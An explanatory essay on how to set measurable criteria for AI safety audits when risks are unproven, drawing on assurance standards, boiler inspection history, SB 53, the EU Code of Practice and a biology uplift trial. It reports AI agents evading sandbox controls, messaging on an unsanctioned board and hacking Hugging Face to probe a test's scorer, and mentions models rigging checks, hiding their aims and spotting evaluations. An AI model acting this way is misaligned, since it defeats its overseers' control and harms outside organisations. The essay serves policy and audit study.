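# How to set measurable standards for an AI safety audit when the risks are largely unproven

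## What does an audit need, and why are unproven risks a problem for it?

An AI safety audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated criteria. The auditor reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Independent examiners already do similar work on company accounts, food supply chains and consumer products. AI auditing is still new, and most interest is in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. Their developers know far more about them than customers, insurers or governments do, and keep much of that knowledge confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information cannot close this gap by itself, because some details should stay secret and many need an expert to interpret them.

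An audit needs criteria. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for judging whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. Most such harms also have no history of accidents on which to base rules, although AI systems did cause real cyber security incidents in 2026.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

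Accountants call an examination of this type an assurance engagement. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the conclusion gives its readers. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers engagements on anything other than historical financial information. The board reserves the word "audit" for financial work, but people in AI use it more loosely.

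Suppose a developer claims that its chat model, with all safeguards on, gives no meaningful help to someone planning a cyberattack. The developer is the responsible party because it answers for the model. The auditor, whom the standard calls the practitioner, must be independent of the developer. The intended users are the people who will rely on the report, perhaps a bank that wants to buy the model and the bank's insurer. The subject matter is the model's behaviour with its safeguards on.

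Criteria are the benchmarks used to measure that behaviour. Here they might specify a set of attack tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the success rate at which help becomes "meaningful". Evidence is whatever the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, such as test logs, internal records and staff interviews. It has to be sufficient in both quantity and quality. The auditor then sets out the conclusion in a written report.

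An audit can be an attestation engagement, in which the developer or a laboratory it hires runs the tests and the auditor checks the results, or a direct engagement, in which the auditor runs the tests. The choice matters in AI because the people who know how to test a model properly often work for the company that made it.

A model's output also varies from one run to the next, while financial statements don't change, as Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, an essay from the audit firm BABL AI. The profession has not agreed on how many runs make a sufficient sample.

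Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the model meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and gives a negative conclusion that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the model fails the criteria. A hurried reader can easily mistake the negative wording for the positive. Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to four "AI Assurance Levels" for frontier developers.

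### What an audit is not

The vocabulary in this field is inconsistent. ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper by an accountancy body and an accounting firm, notes that policy documents sometimes use "audit", "assurance", "certification" and "benchmark testing" interchangeably, and that "audit" has even covered investigative journalism. The terms are worth keeping distinct because their differences affect what a reader may conclude.

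An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, a model might solve 12 of 50 hacking tasks. An audit may use this result as evidence, but it also needs a criterion for deciding whether 12 is too many and an independent person who takes responsibility for the answer.

Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail. It resembles penetration testing in computer security, where hired attackers look for weaknesses that are not on any checklist. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include it because structured tests miss new kinds of failure. They also concede that its results depend on the testers' skill, which makes it a poor way to compare two companies.

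Certification is a formal confirmation that a product or organisation conforms to a standard. The best-known AI example, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI risks, including its policies, responsibilities and documentation. Brown objects that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs. Certifying the management system therefore doesn't show whether the model's outputs are biased.

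### When are criteria good enough?

The IAASB lists five characteristics that criteria need before an auditor may use them. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Characteristic | What it requires | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended users decide | A hospital needs a model's error rate on drug doses more than its score on school exams |
| Completeness | The criteria leave out nothing that could change the users' decision | A test of refusals in English alone ignores everyone who asks in another language |
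| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Two auditors with the same tools and number of attempts report similar success rates |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | A developer may not pick only the tasks that its model already refuses |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | "One attack in 100 succeeded" informs a buyer better than an unexplained safety score of 0.73 |

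Vague expectations do not count as criteria. As Brown observes, an auditor cannot check the claim that a system "is fair", but can check whether its selection rates for different groups stay within a defined tolerance. The accountancy institute ICAEW offers a test for laws and regulations. If two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under a rule, the rule is probably too vague to audit against. For example, under a hypothetical duty to "maintain adequate safeguards against catastrophic misuse", one developer could block a list of forbidden words, another could monitor every conversation, and both could claim to comply.

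To remedy this, ICAEW suggests that management write down how it has interpreted the rule, so that the auditor can judge the company against both. This works fairly well when the rule is nearly specific enough. When the rule contains almost no detail, the company ends up writing most of the criteria it is judged against, which makes them less neutral. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to serve a rational purpose if the intended users chose the criteria or helped choose them.

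Auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, provided they meet the users' needs and nothing suggests they are unsuitable. If somebody designed the criteria for one engagement, the auditor cannot presume this and has to check that they are suitable. According to Brown, most criteria in AI auditing today are of this second kind.

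An auditor who finds no suitable criteria, and cannot get the problem fixed, must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the report cannot claim to follow the standard. Moving from reasonable to limited assurance does not help, because criteria unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. The auditor can, however, narrow the subject. If suitable criteria exist for one aspect of a system, the IAASB allows an engagement on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole system.

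This is a sensible way around the problem, but a risky one. A developer could commission an audit of its public chatbot's refusals, for which criteria are fairly easy to write, and leave a more powerful internal model unexamined. Even if every sentence in the report were true, a reader could mistake a finding about one part of the company for a finding about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

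### How boilers got their criteria

Safety criteria usually come from past failures, as they did in German boiler inspection. On 28 January 1865, a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. Prussia had required approval for boilers since 1831 and had sent officials to inspect them since 1856, but Mannheim was in Baden, which had no inspections. *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local-history page from Meile der Innovationen, reports that 22 businessmen founded a society on 6 January 1866 to inspect and insure boilers. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* records that they followed an English model of voluntary inspection.

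The society's first full-time engineer, Carl Isambert, began work in October 1868. He found badly designed boilers, wedged safety valves, and owners and staff who often did not know how to run the machines safely. He had far fewer complaints on his second tour. Within ten years Germany had twenty such associations, the forerunners of the TÜV organisations that now inspect German cars, lifts and fairground rides. Meile der Innovationen credits the inspections with a rapid fall in explosions but gives no counts, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

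For about fifteen years, the inspectors had no common written criteria and decided for themselves what a sound boiler looked like. Binding principles for testing materials came in 1881, and guidelines for calculating the boiler body in 1884. So inspection can start before anybody has agreed on a standard, which is encouraging for AI. But Isambert was looking for visible faults that had already killed people.

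Other industries took a similar path. Brundage and colleagues recall that approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after the drug sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937, and that the thalidomide tragedy led to further requirements on drugs' effectiveness. Aviation is a partial exception. Its leaders supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without them, although later crashes led to considerably tighter rules.

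### What is missing when nothing has exploded yet

A record of past losses shows how often failures happen. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reported an insurer's count of 170 boiler explosions in the United States in the previous year, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, with 47. An insurer can use figures like these to set a premium, and an inspector can use them to decide where to go first.

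AI has incident counts too. ACCA and EY cite OECD figures in which the monthly average of adverse incidents rose from 32 in November 2022 to 614 in January 2025. But use of AI also grew enormously over that period, and the counts don't measure how often a system fails per use. They are even less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

When an accident has already happened, investigators can also look for its causes. The accounts of the Mannheim explosion agree on low water and excessive pressure; Meile der Innovationen traces these to a crack in the hull, while the article *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* adds poor maintenance. An inspector can check for each of these. For an AI catastrophe that nobody has seen, the standard-setter has to imagine a chain of events that leads to it and test for one of the links. If the real chain is different,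 a model can pass every test because the tests measure the wrong thing. The IAASB warns auditors to expect less objective evidence when the subject lies in the future.

The hardest thing to replace is a way to check whether passing the audit predicts safety. With boilers, people could at least use numbers to argue about this. According to Hansard for 18 June 1895, James Bryce, the President of the Board of Trade, told Parliament that about one British boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871, though he had to guess how many boilers there were. He also recalled that a select committee had opposed compulsory inspection in 1871, partly on the grounds that periodic inspection could not have prevented many of the explosions. With enough records, anyone could test that view by comparing explosion rates for inspected and uninspected boilers.

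Inspectors still get things wrong. DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained* appeared just after the collapse of a Brazilian dam that TÜV Süd had recently inspected. The collapse killed hundreds of people. After such a disaster, engineers can review the inspection to ask which check should have caught the fault. An auditor of an unproven AI risk has no such disaster to learn from. If a model passes and no catastrophe follows, the audit may have been sound, the model may never have been dangerous, or everyone may have been lucky.

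### No agreed criteria

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI was universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain from a market in audits, so the finding goes against their interests.

Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, had already exposed the same gap. The European Commission modelled these audits on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. Brown says the audit firms coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies, but had few criteria for how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to build its own from the text of the law. BABL AI had lobbied for the ISAE 3000 approach, and Brown naturally defends it, but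 the account of what went wrong is specific and fits what Brundage and colleagues found. Lawmakers have noticed the problem too. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of independent AI verification, due by 1 November, that must consider, among other things, whether identifiable and measurable metrics for risk are available.

Better criteria will have to meet conflicting demands. The IAASB requires that intended users can see the criteria, while Brundage and colleagues want protection against gaming, since a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. The solution is probably to publish the criterion (what the auditor measures, under what conditions, and what result counts as a failure) and keep the individual test questions private.

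Anyone drafting such a standard has to decide three things. The first is which harms the audit should examine, because nobody can judge whether the criteria are complete without knowing what they are meant to cover. The second is which measures should stand in for harms that have not happened, and what result counts as a pass. The third is which auditors are fit to do the work. Several US states are already considering legislation on this last question.

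## Which unproven harms should an audit examine?

Some unproven harms have much more evidence behind them than others. Nobody has seen an AI system cause a pandemic, but in July 2026 a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) broke into another company's computers. If auditors apply the same standard to both harms, they will either require evidence about pandemics that nobody can supply or overlook what is already known about break-ins.

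### A scale of evidence

Five levels are enough for most purposes. The examples are illustrations.

| Level of evidence | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument only | Somebody has described a plausible chain of events, but nobody has observed the dangerous links | A model improves itself faster than people can follow |
| Capability shown in a test | The model can do something dangerous when testers push it | A model writes working attack code on request |
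| Behaviour shown in a test | The model does it when nobody asks | Told to repair a program, a model rigs the check on the repair |
| Real incident, limited damage | It happened outside the test, at a cost people could absorb | An agent breaks into a real company |
| Realised severe harm | Many people died or lost a great deal | An AI-run attack shuts down hospitals and patients die |

The scale measures how much people know about a harm, not how bad it would be, so a risk supported only by argument could still be the worst one. Harms also don't have to pass through every level. Whether a model misbehaves unprompted matters a great deal for loss of control, but it hardly matters if a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen, because the terrorist supplies the intention.

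*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts harms more coarsely, using two categories from an international review by 96 experts. The first category, harms with clear and established evidence, covers scams, intimate images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable outputs and privacy violations. The second, harms with unclear but growing evidence, covers large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts interpreted this growing evidence to mean that such risks were decades away, while others expected harm to whole societies within months. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking has become stronger since the report came out in June 2025.

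### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

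The task did not involve attacking Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents attacked mainly to work out how the test's scorer operated, and less to steal answers. It also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

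OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion back to May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

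Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes a series of attacks that year on government and business websites by agents whose hacking skills were being tested.

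These incidents showed that success on an artificial hacking task can carry over to a real company with real defences, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before 2026. They also give auditors their first list of actual faults in safeguards. An auditor can now ask whether the test environment really has no route to the internet, who receives the alerts, and what happened after the last alert.

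The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Breaking into a company that hosts datasets is very different from disabling a power grid. The models were also in a test that rewarded hacking, so their conduct tells us less about how a model would behave on an ordinary task, such as planning a holiday. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, so an auditor should replay the recorded attack against those guardrails before accepting it. Even if the claim is right, it is only partly reassuring. The models did the damage while running inside OpenAI without those guardrails, so an audit of the public chatbot would have missed it.

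Independent scrutiny of the episode was also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI says the behaviour began in May, so most of its history falls outside that week.

Brundage and colleagues draw from aviation the lesson that near misses are often early warnings of later failures. For cyber attacks, it seems fair to extrapolate from several small incidents to a large one, since the same weak isolation could let an agent reach a more dangerous target. But this inference doesn't carry over to other harms, so what happened at Hugging Face doesn't change the odds of an engineered pandemic.

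### Where five harms stand

| Harm | Highest level reached by late 2026 | What nobody has yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Real incident, limited damage | An attack led by AI that kills people or costs billions |
| Loss of control | Real incident, limited damage (on a broad definition) | A model that its developer cannot stop |
| Biological misuse | Capability shown in tests | An attack that succeeded because of AI help |
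| Large-scale manipulation | Capability shown in tests | A whole population misled, with AI as the clear cause |
| Automated AI research | Capability for parts of the work; argument only for the catastrophe | AI research with no human researchers |

Cyber attack is the easiest harm to justify including in an audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says that hypothetical risks have become documented concerns. It cites models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

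Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. The July breach, in which a model evaded its developer's restrictions, counts if such evasion is enough. If the term requires that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down the model, the breach was at most a partial and temporary case. OpenAI itself called it a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intends) as much as of security. Bommasani and colleagues report that, by 2025, tests had already caught models appearing to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, exploiting loopholes to score well, and recognising that they were being evaluated.

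Evidence about the risk of biological misuse comes from tests of models and from developers' precautions. OpenAI's o3, an old model by 2026 standards, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But answering questions about viruses is only one part of making a weapon, so researchers have also run a trial with novices in a real laboratory (described in the next section).

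Manipulation is hard to classify as proven or unproven because small and large versions of it differ so much. Criminals already use cloned voices in financial scams, and chatbots have changed people's opinions in experiments. But regulators worry about AI distorting beliefs across a whole population, where its effect would be very hard to separate from that of newspapers, politicians and other influences.

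Automated AI research is more a possible cause of harm than a harm in itself. The fear is that AI systems that do all the work of building their successors could improve too quickly for anyone to check them. Ziosi and colleagues still describe this full automation as a potential development. An auditor can treat it as something that would bring on the other four harms sooner and leave less time to respond.

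### Three ways to fix the scope

California's approach is to set a minimum size for the disaster. SB 53, a law of September 2025, applies to developers of the largest models. As the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

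- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Numbers make a definition easier to apply, but nobody derived these from data. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft gives the figure as 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as 50. The words "single incident" matter just as much, because they exclude a model that contributed to one death in each of 200 separate incidents. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere.

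The law might not have required OpenAI to report the July intrusion. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most kinds of incident on the law's list require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens within an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's models got round the company's controls during a hacking evaluation, and lawyers could dispute whether that evaluation was "designed to elicit" an escape.

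The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code starts from a list of four "systemic risks" that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists automated AI research as a possible cause of loss of control.

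Signatories must also search for risks that are not on the list. Suppose a developer receives complaints that heavy users of its chatbot have stopped seeing their friends. The developer starts with five broad types of risk (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), whose examples include public mental health. It collects what it knows, including incidents and near misses. Then it asks whether the problem is specific to highly capable models, would significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale. It also considers how fast the harm could develop and whether anyone could reverse it. If the risk qualifies, the developer writes scenarios for it and analyses it alongside the four named risks.

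This procedure is weakened by the fact that the developer runs the search and has a good reason to find nothing. But an auditor can check the records of the search to see whether the developer ignored complaints or dismissed a risk without giving reasons. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. Signatories should consider where capabilities and adoption are heading, not only what today's model has done.

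Brundage and colleagues sort risks into four categories by how the harm comes about: intentional misuse; unintended system behaviour, which includes loss of control; failures of information security, such as the theft of a model; and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They include only harms that can be linked directly to something a company did or failed to do. They therefore leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, but do not oppose audits of those changes.

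They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm. This is useful evidence that the list is complete for harms that have already occurred, but not for unprecedented catastrophes, since the database has no entries for them.

The table gives a reading of how each approach would treat the same five cases.

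| Case | SB 53 | EU Code | Four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps to design a biological weapon | In, if the toll could pass the line | In, by name | In, as misuse |
| An agent escapes a test and hacks a company | In, if such an attack could pass the line | In, by name | In, as unintended behaviour |
| A thief copies an unreleased model | In, through security practices that developers must describe | In, through required security measures | In, as information security |
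| A chatbot makes thousands of users dependent on it | Out | In, if the developer's search finds it | In, as a social phenomenon |
| Workers lose skills over 20 years | Out | In, if the developer's search finds it | Out |

The European method is the best base for an audit standard. Its fixed list stops a developer from commissioning an audit of only its easiest risks, and its search lets the audit cover new harms. Information security is worth adding as a separate subject, since a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. California's numbers work better for deciding when a company must alert the government than what an auditor should examine.

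### When the ranking depends on a guess

No auditor can examine everything with equal care, and an obvious way to choose is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability. Take two invented harms. Harm A has a 50% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. Harm B has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected yearly losses are:

- A: 0.5 × $100 million = $50 million
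- B: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

B ranks first. But A's probability could come from years of records, while B's is somebody's estimate. If B's true probability could be ten times lower or higher, its expected loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. A ranks first if B's probability is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Waiting ten years would do little to show which figure for B is right, because the chance of getting through that time without B is 99.9% under the low figure and still about 90% under the high one. Ten years of A, by contrast, would produce about five losses to study.

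Uncertainty about the probability raises the expected loss here, although some people conclude that such an uncertain number should count for less. If we give equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, the average probability is 0.37% and the expected loss rises to $370 million, because the high figure adds far more to the average than the low one takes away. The equal weights are also a guess.

The choice also depends on how much harm an audit would prevent. Suppose auditors understand A well, and an audit would prevent 40% of its expected loss, saving $20 million a year. If an audit of B would prevent only 5%, it would save $5 million a year on the central estimate, $500,000 on the low one and $50 million on the high one. A sensible programme would probably cover both. But A would never count as catastrophic under California's definition, even though it would cost $1 billion over an average 20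 years.

### How much evidence should come first?

The international review behind the California report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm.

Many people would rather wait for evidence of harm before regulating AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, in 2024 because he said regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as saying that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches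 people at nearly all mental tasks) "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. On this view, policymakers should not act on speculative estimates.

This is a good objection to the figure for harm B, because "0.1%" looks like a measurement, and anyone free to choose between 0.01% and 1% can justify almost any policy. But it doesn't justify leaving B out of an audit. An auditor who gives A priority because B is speculative is in effect assuming that B's probability is below one in 2,000, and has no data for that either. Auditors can also do much of their work without a probability. For example, they can check whether a test environment is sealed without knowing how likely a model is to try to leave it.

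Casper and colleagues object to the demand for evidence for a different reason. They argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample, so a policy that relies on it will systematically neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, such as openly hateful statements, and know less about subtle bias. Some systems also work well until they fail badly. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of those successes.

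They also compare calls for more AI evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. This is the least convincing part of their case, because tobacco companies cast doubt on harm that scientists had already found in smokers, while some AI risks have no known victims. Bommasani and colleagues cite the same history but decline to suggest that AI companies share those motives. The comparison is a reason to ask who is calling for delay, but it isn't evidence about whether the risk is real.

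Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction for auditing between substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with its systems, and process rules, which govern how it goes about its work. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone record-keeping, incident reports or outside risk assessments, because these help produce the missing evidence. Developers may object to the burden, and Casper and colleagues reply that the leading ones have already promised to do much of this. That reply is fair for a light requirement such as a registration form, but an audit with deep access takes scarce specialists and months of staff time, so its burden deserves more attention than Casper and colleagues give it.

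The two sides have moved closer together. Bommasani was also the lead author of a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise for its vague demands for evidence. The 2025 California report recommends rules that generate evidence, and it counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, whose extensive damage can be predicted without observing an explosion. The analogy makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, since physicists understand a nuclear explosion far better than anyone understands how a model might escape control. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as an attempt to ease the dilemma by producing information for later decisions.

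People still disagree about how much evidence should justify expensive action, such as holding back a model. Deciding what an audit should examine costs less, and the strength of the evidence for each harm can guide what the auditor asks. For automated AI research, the auditor can ask whether the developer tracks how much of the work its models do, and who would notice a sudden jump. For biological misuse, the auditor can examine test results and safeguards. For cyber attacks, the auditor can go further and treat a known fault, such as an alert that nobody acted on, as a failure.

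### Do speculative harms crowd out present ones?

Critics object that time spent on imagined catastrophes is taken from people whom AI is harming now, such as job applicants rejected by a biased hiring model and victims of fake intimate images. Attention and money are limited, and a developer may well prefer discussing a distant disaster to discussing a current complaint.

Audits of present and speculative harms involve some of the same work. An auditor looking for fraud and one looking for signs that a model is evading its controls can use the same logs, complaints and incident reports. The specialists overlap less, so moving money away from biosecurity would not produce more experts on hiring bias. Harms can also go from speculative to present, as hacking did in 2026.

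People who worry about present harms should also be wary of demanding strict proof, because their opponents can demand it of them. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who dismissed action on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it.

But the objection holds for some audits. An audit that followed only California's definition of catastrophic risk would ignore nearly every harm with clear and established evidence. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for expertise in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety as well as cyber security. Few audit teams will have all of that, but a standard can at least require the auditor to list, on the first page of the report, the harms that nobody examined.

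## What can be measured before a harm has happened?

Before a harm has happened, an auditor has to measure something else in its place, called a proxy measure. Doctors, for example, measure blood pressure because long studies have linked high readings to strokes. No such studies link a model's test scores to catastrophes, so anyone who uses a score has to argue that it predicts the harm, and that argument may be wrong even when the score is accurate.

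Four kinds of proxy cover most of what auditors can measure today.

| Proxy | Typical units | How testers get the number | What must be true for the number to bear on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what a system can do when it is made to do its best | Share of tasks solved; length or cost of the tasks | Give the model hard tasks, often with its safeguards off | Real conditions resemble the test, and somebody would put the ability to harmful use |
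| Propensity: how often a system behaves in a given way when nobody asks it to | Share of runs that contain the behaviour | Put the model in realistic situations and read what it did | The model behaves the same way in real work, and such situations come up often enough to matter |
| Safeguard strength: how hard it is to get past a protective measure | Expert hours needed to defeat it; share of attacks blocked | Have skilled people attack it | Real attackers have no more skill, time or access than the testers |
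| Organisational practice: what the company does about risk | Share of required steps completed; hours from an alert to a response | Inspect records, interview staff, run drills | The steps reduce the harm, and staff also follow them when no auditor is there |

More testing can make a number more precise, but it doesn't make the assumption in the last column true.

### From a quiz to a laboratory

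One fear is that AI could help a novice cause a biological disaster. The novice would have to want to do it, get useful answers from a model, tell the good answers from the bad, find materials and a place to work, do the laboratory work, and release something that spreads. No test covers all of these steps, and nobody should run one that did.

The proxy that costs the least to run is a quiz, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 beat most expert virologists. A quiz measures only whether the model gives useful answers to someone who can ask the right questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the technical questions in such quizzes, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

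The next step up is to bring novices into a laboratory and watch them attempt real work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has concluded that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But Hong and colleagues found few public studies of hands-on work, and those were short or had ten participants or fewer. With ten people, one talented participant moves the success rate by ten percentage points. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have succeeded using a search engine instead.

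Hong and colleagues ran a controlled trial with 153 people around Boston who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

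Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

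The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a success rate about a quarter lower to one more than two and a half times as high.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. When they planned it, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

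The models are also old by now. The trial ran from late June to late August 2025 with o3, Claude Opus 4 and their contemporaries. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Developers have released several generations since, and users have had more than a year of practice. The participants had four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. The trial is good evidence about what beginners could do with mid-2025 models, but it doesn't establish the most they could do with a model from late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

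A new eight-week trial for every model would be impractical because developers release models faster than researchers could finish the trials. But an occasional trial can show how well the cheaper tests predict laboratory success. Researchers could repeat this trial with current models to see whether the rise in quiz scores since 2025 has come with a rise in laboratory success.

Even a perfect trial would leave most of the chain unmeasured, as a rough sum shows:

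expected attacks per year = people who try × each person's chance of success without AI × the factor by which AI raises that chance

Suppose that 50 people attempt an attack each year and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, which gives 0.005 successful attacks a year. The trial's central estimate multiplies that by 1.42, to 0.0071, and the ends of its interval give 0.0037 and 0.0131. But the 50 and the one in 10,000 are invented, and either could be wrong by a factor of 100, far more than the factor of 3.5 between the ends of the trial's interval. The trial also measured only single tasks in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock. An auditor can report the trial's estimate but should not turn it into a probability of disaster.

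### Breaking into a company that doesn't exist

Cyber tests can follow more of the chain, because a model can carry out a whole attack inside a simulation. AISI built a network called Zero Energy to imitate a company that does sensitive research, and did not deliberately add a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research computers in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

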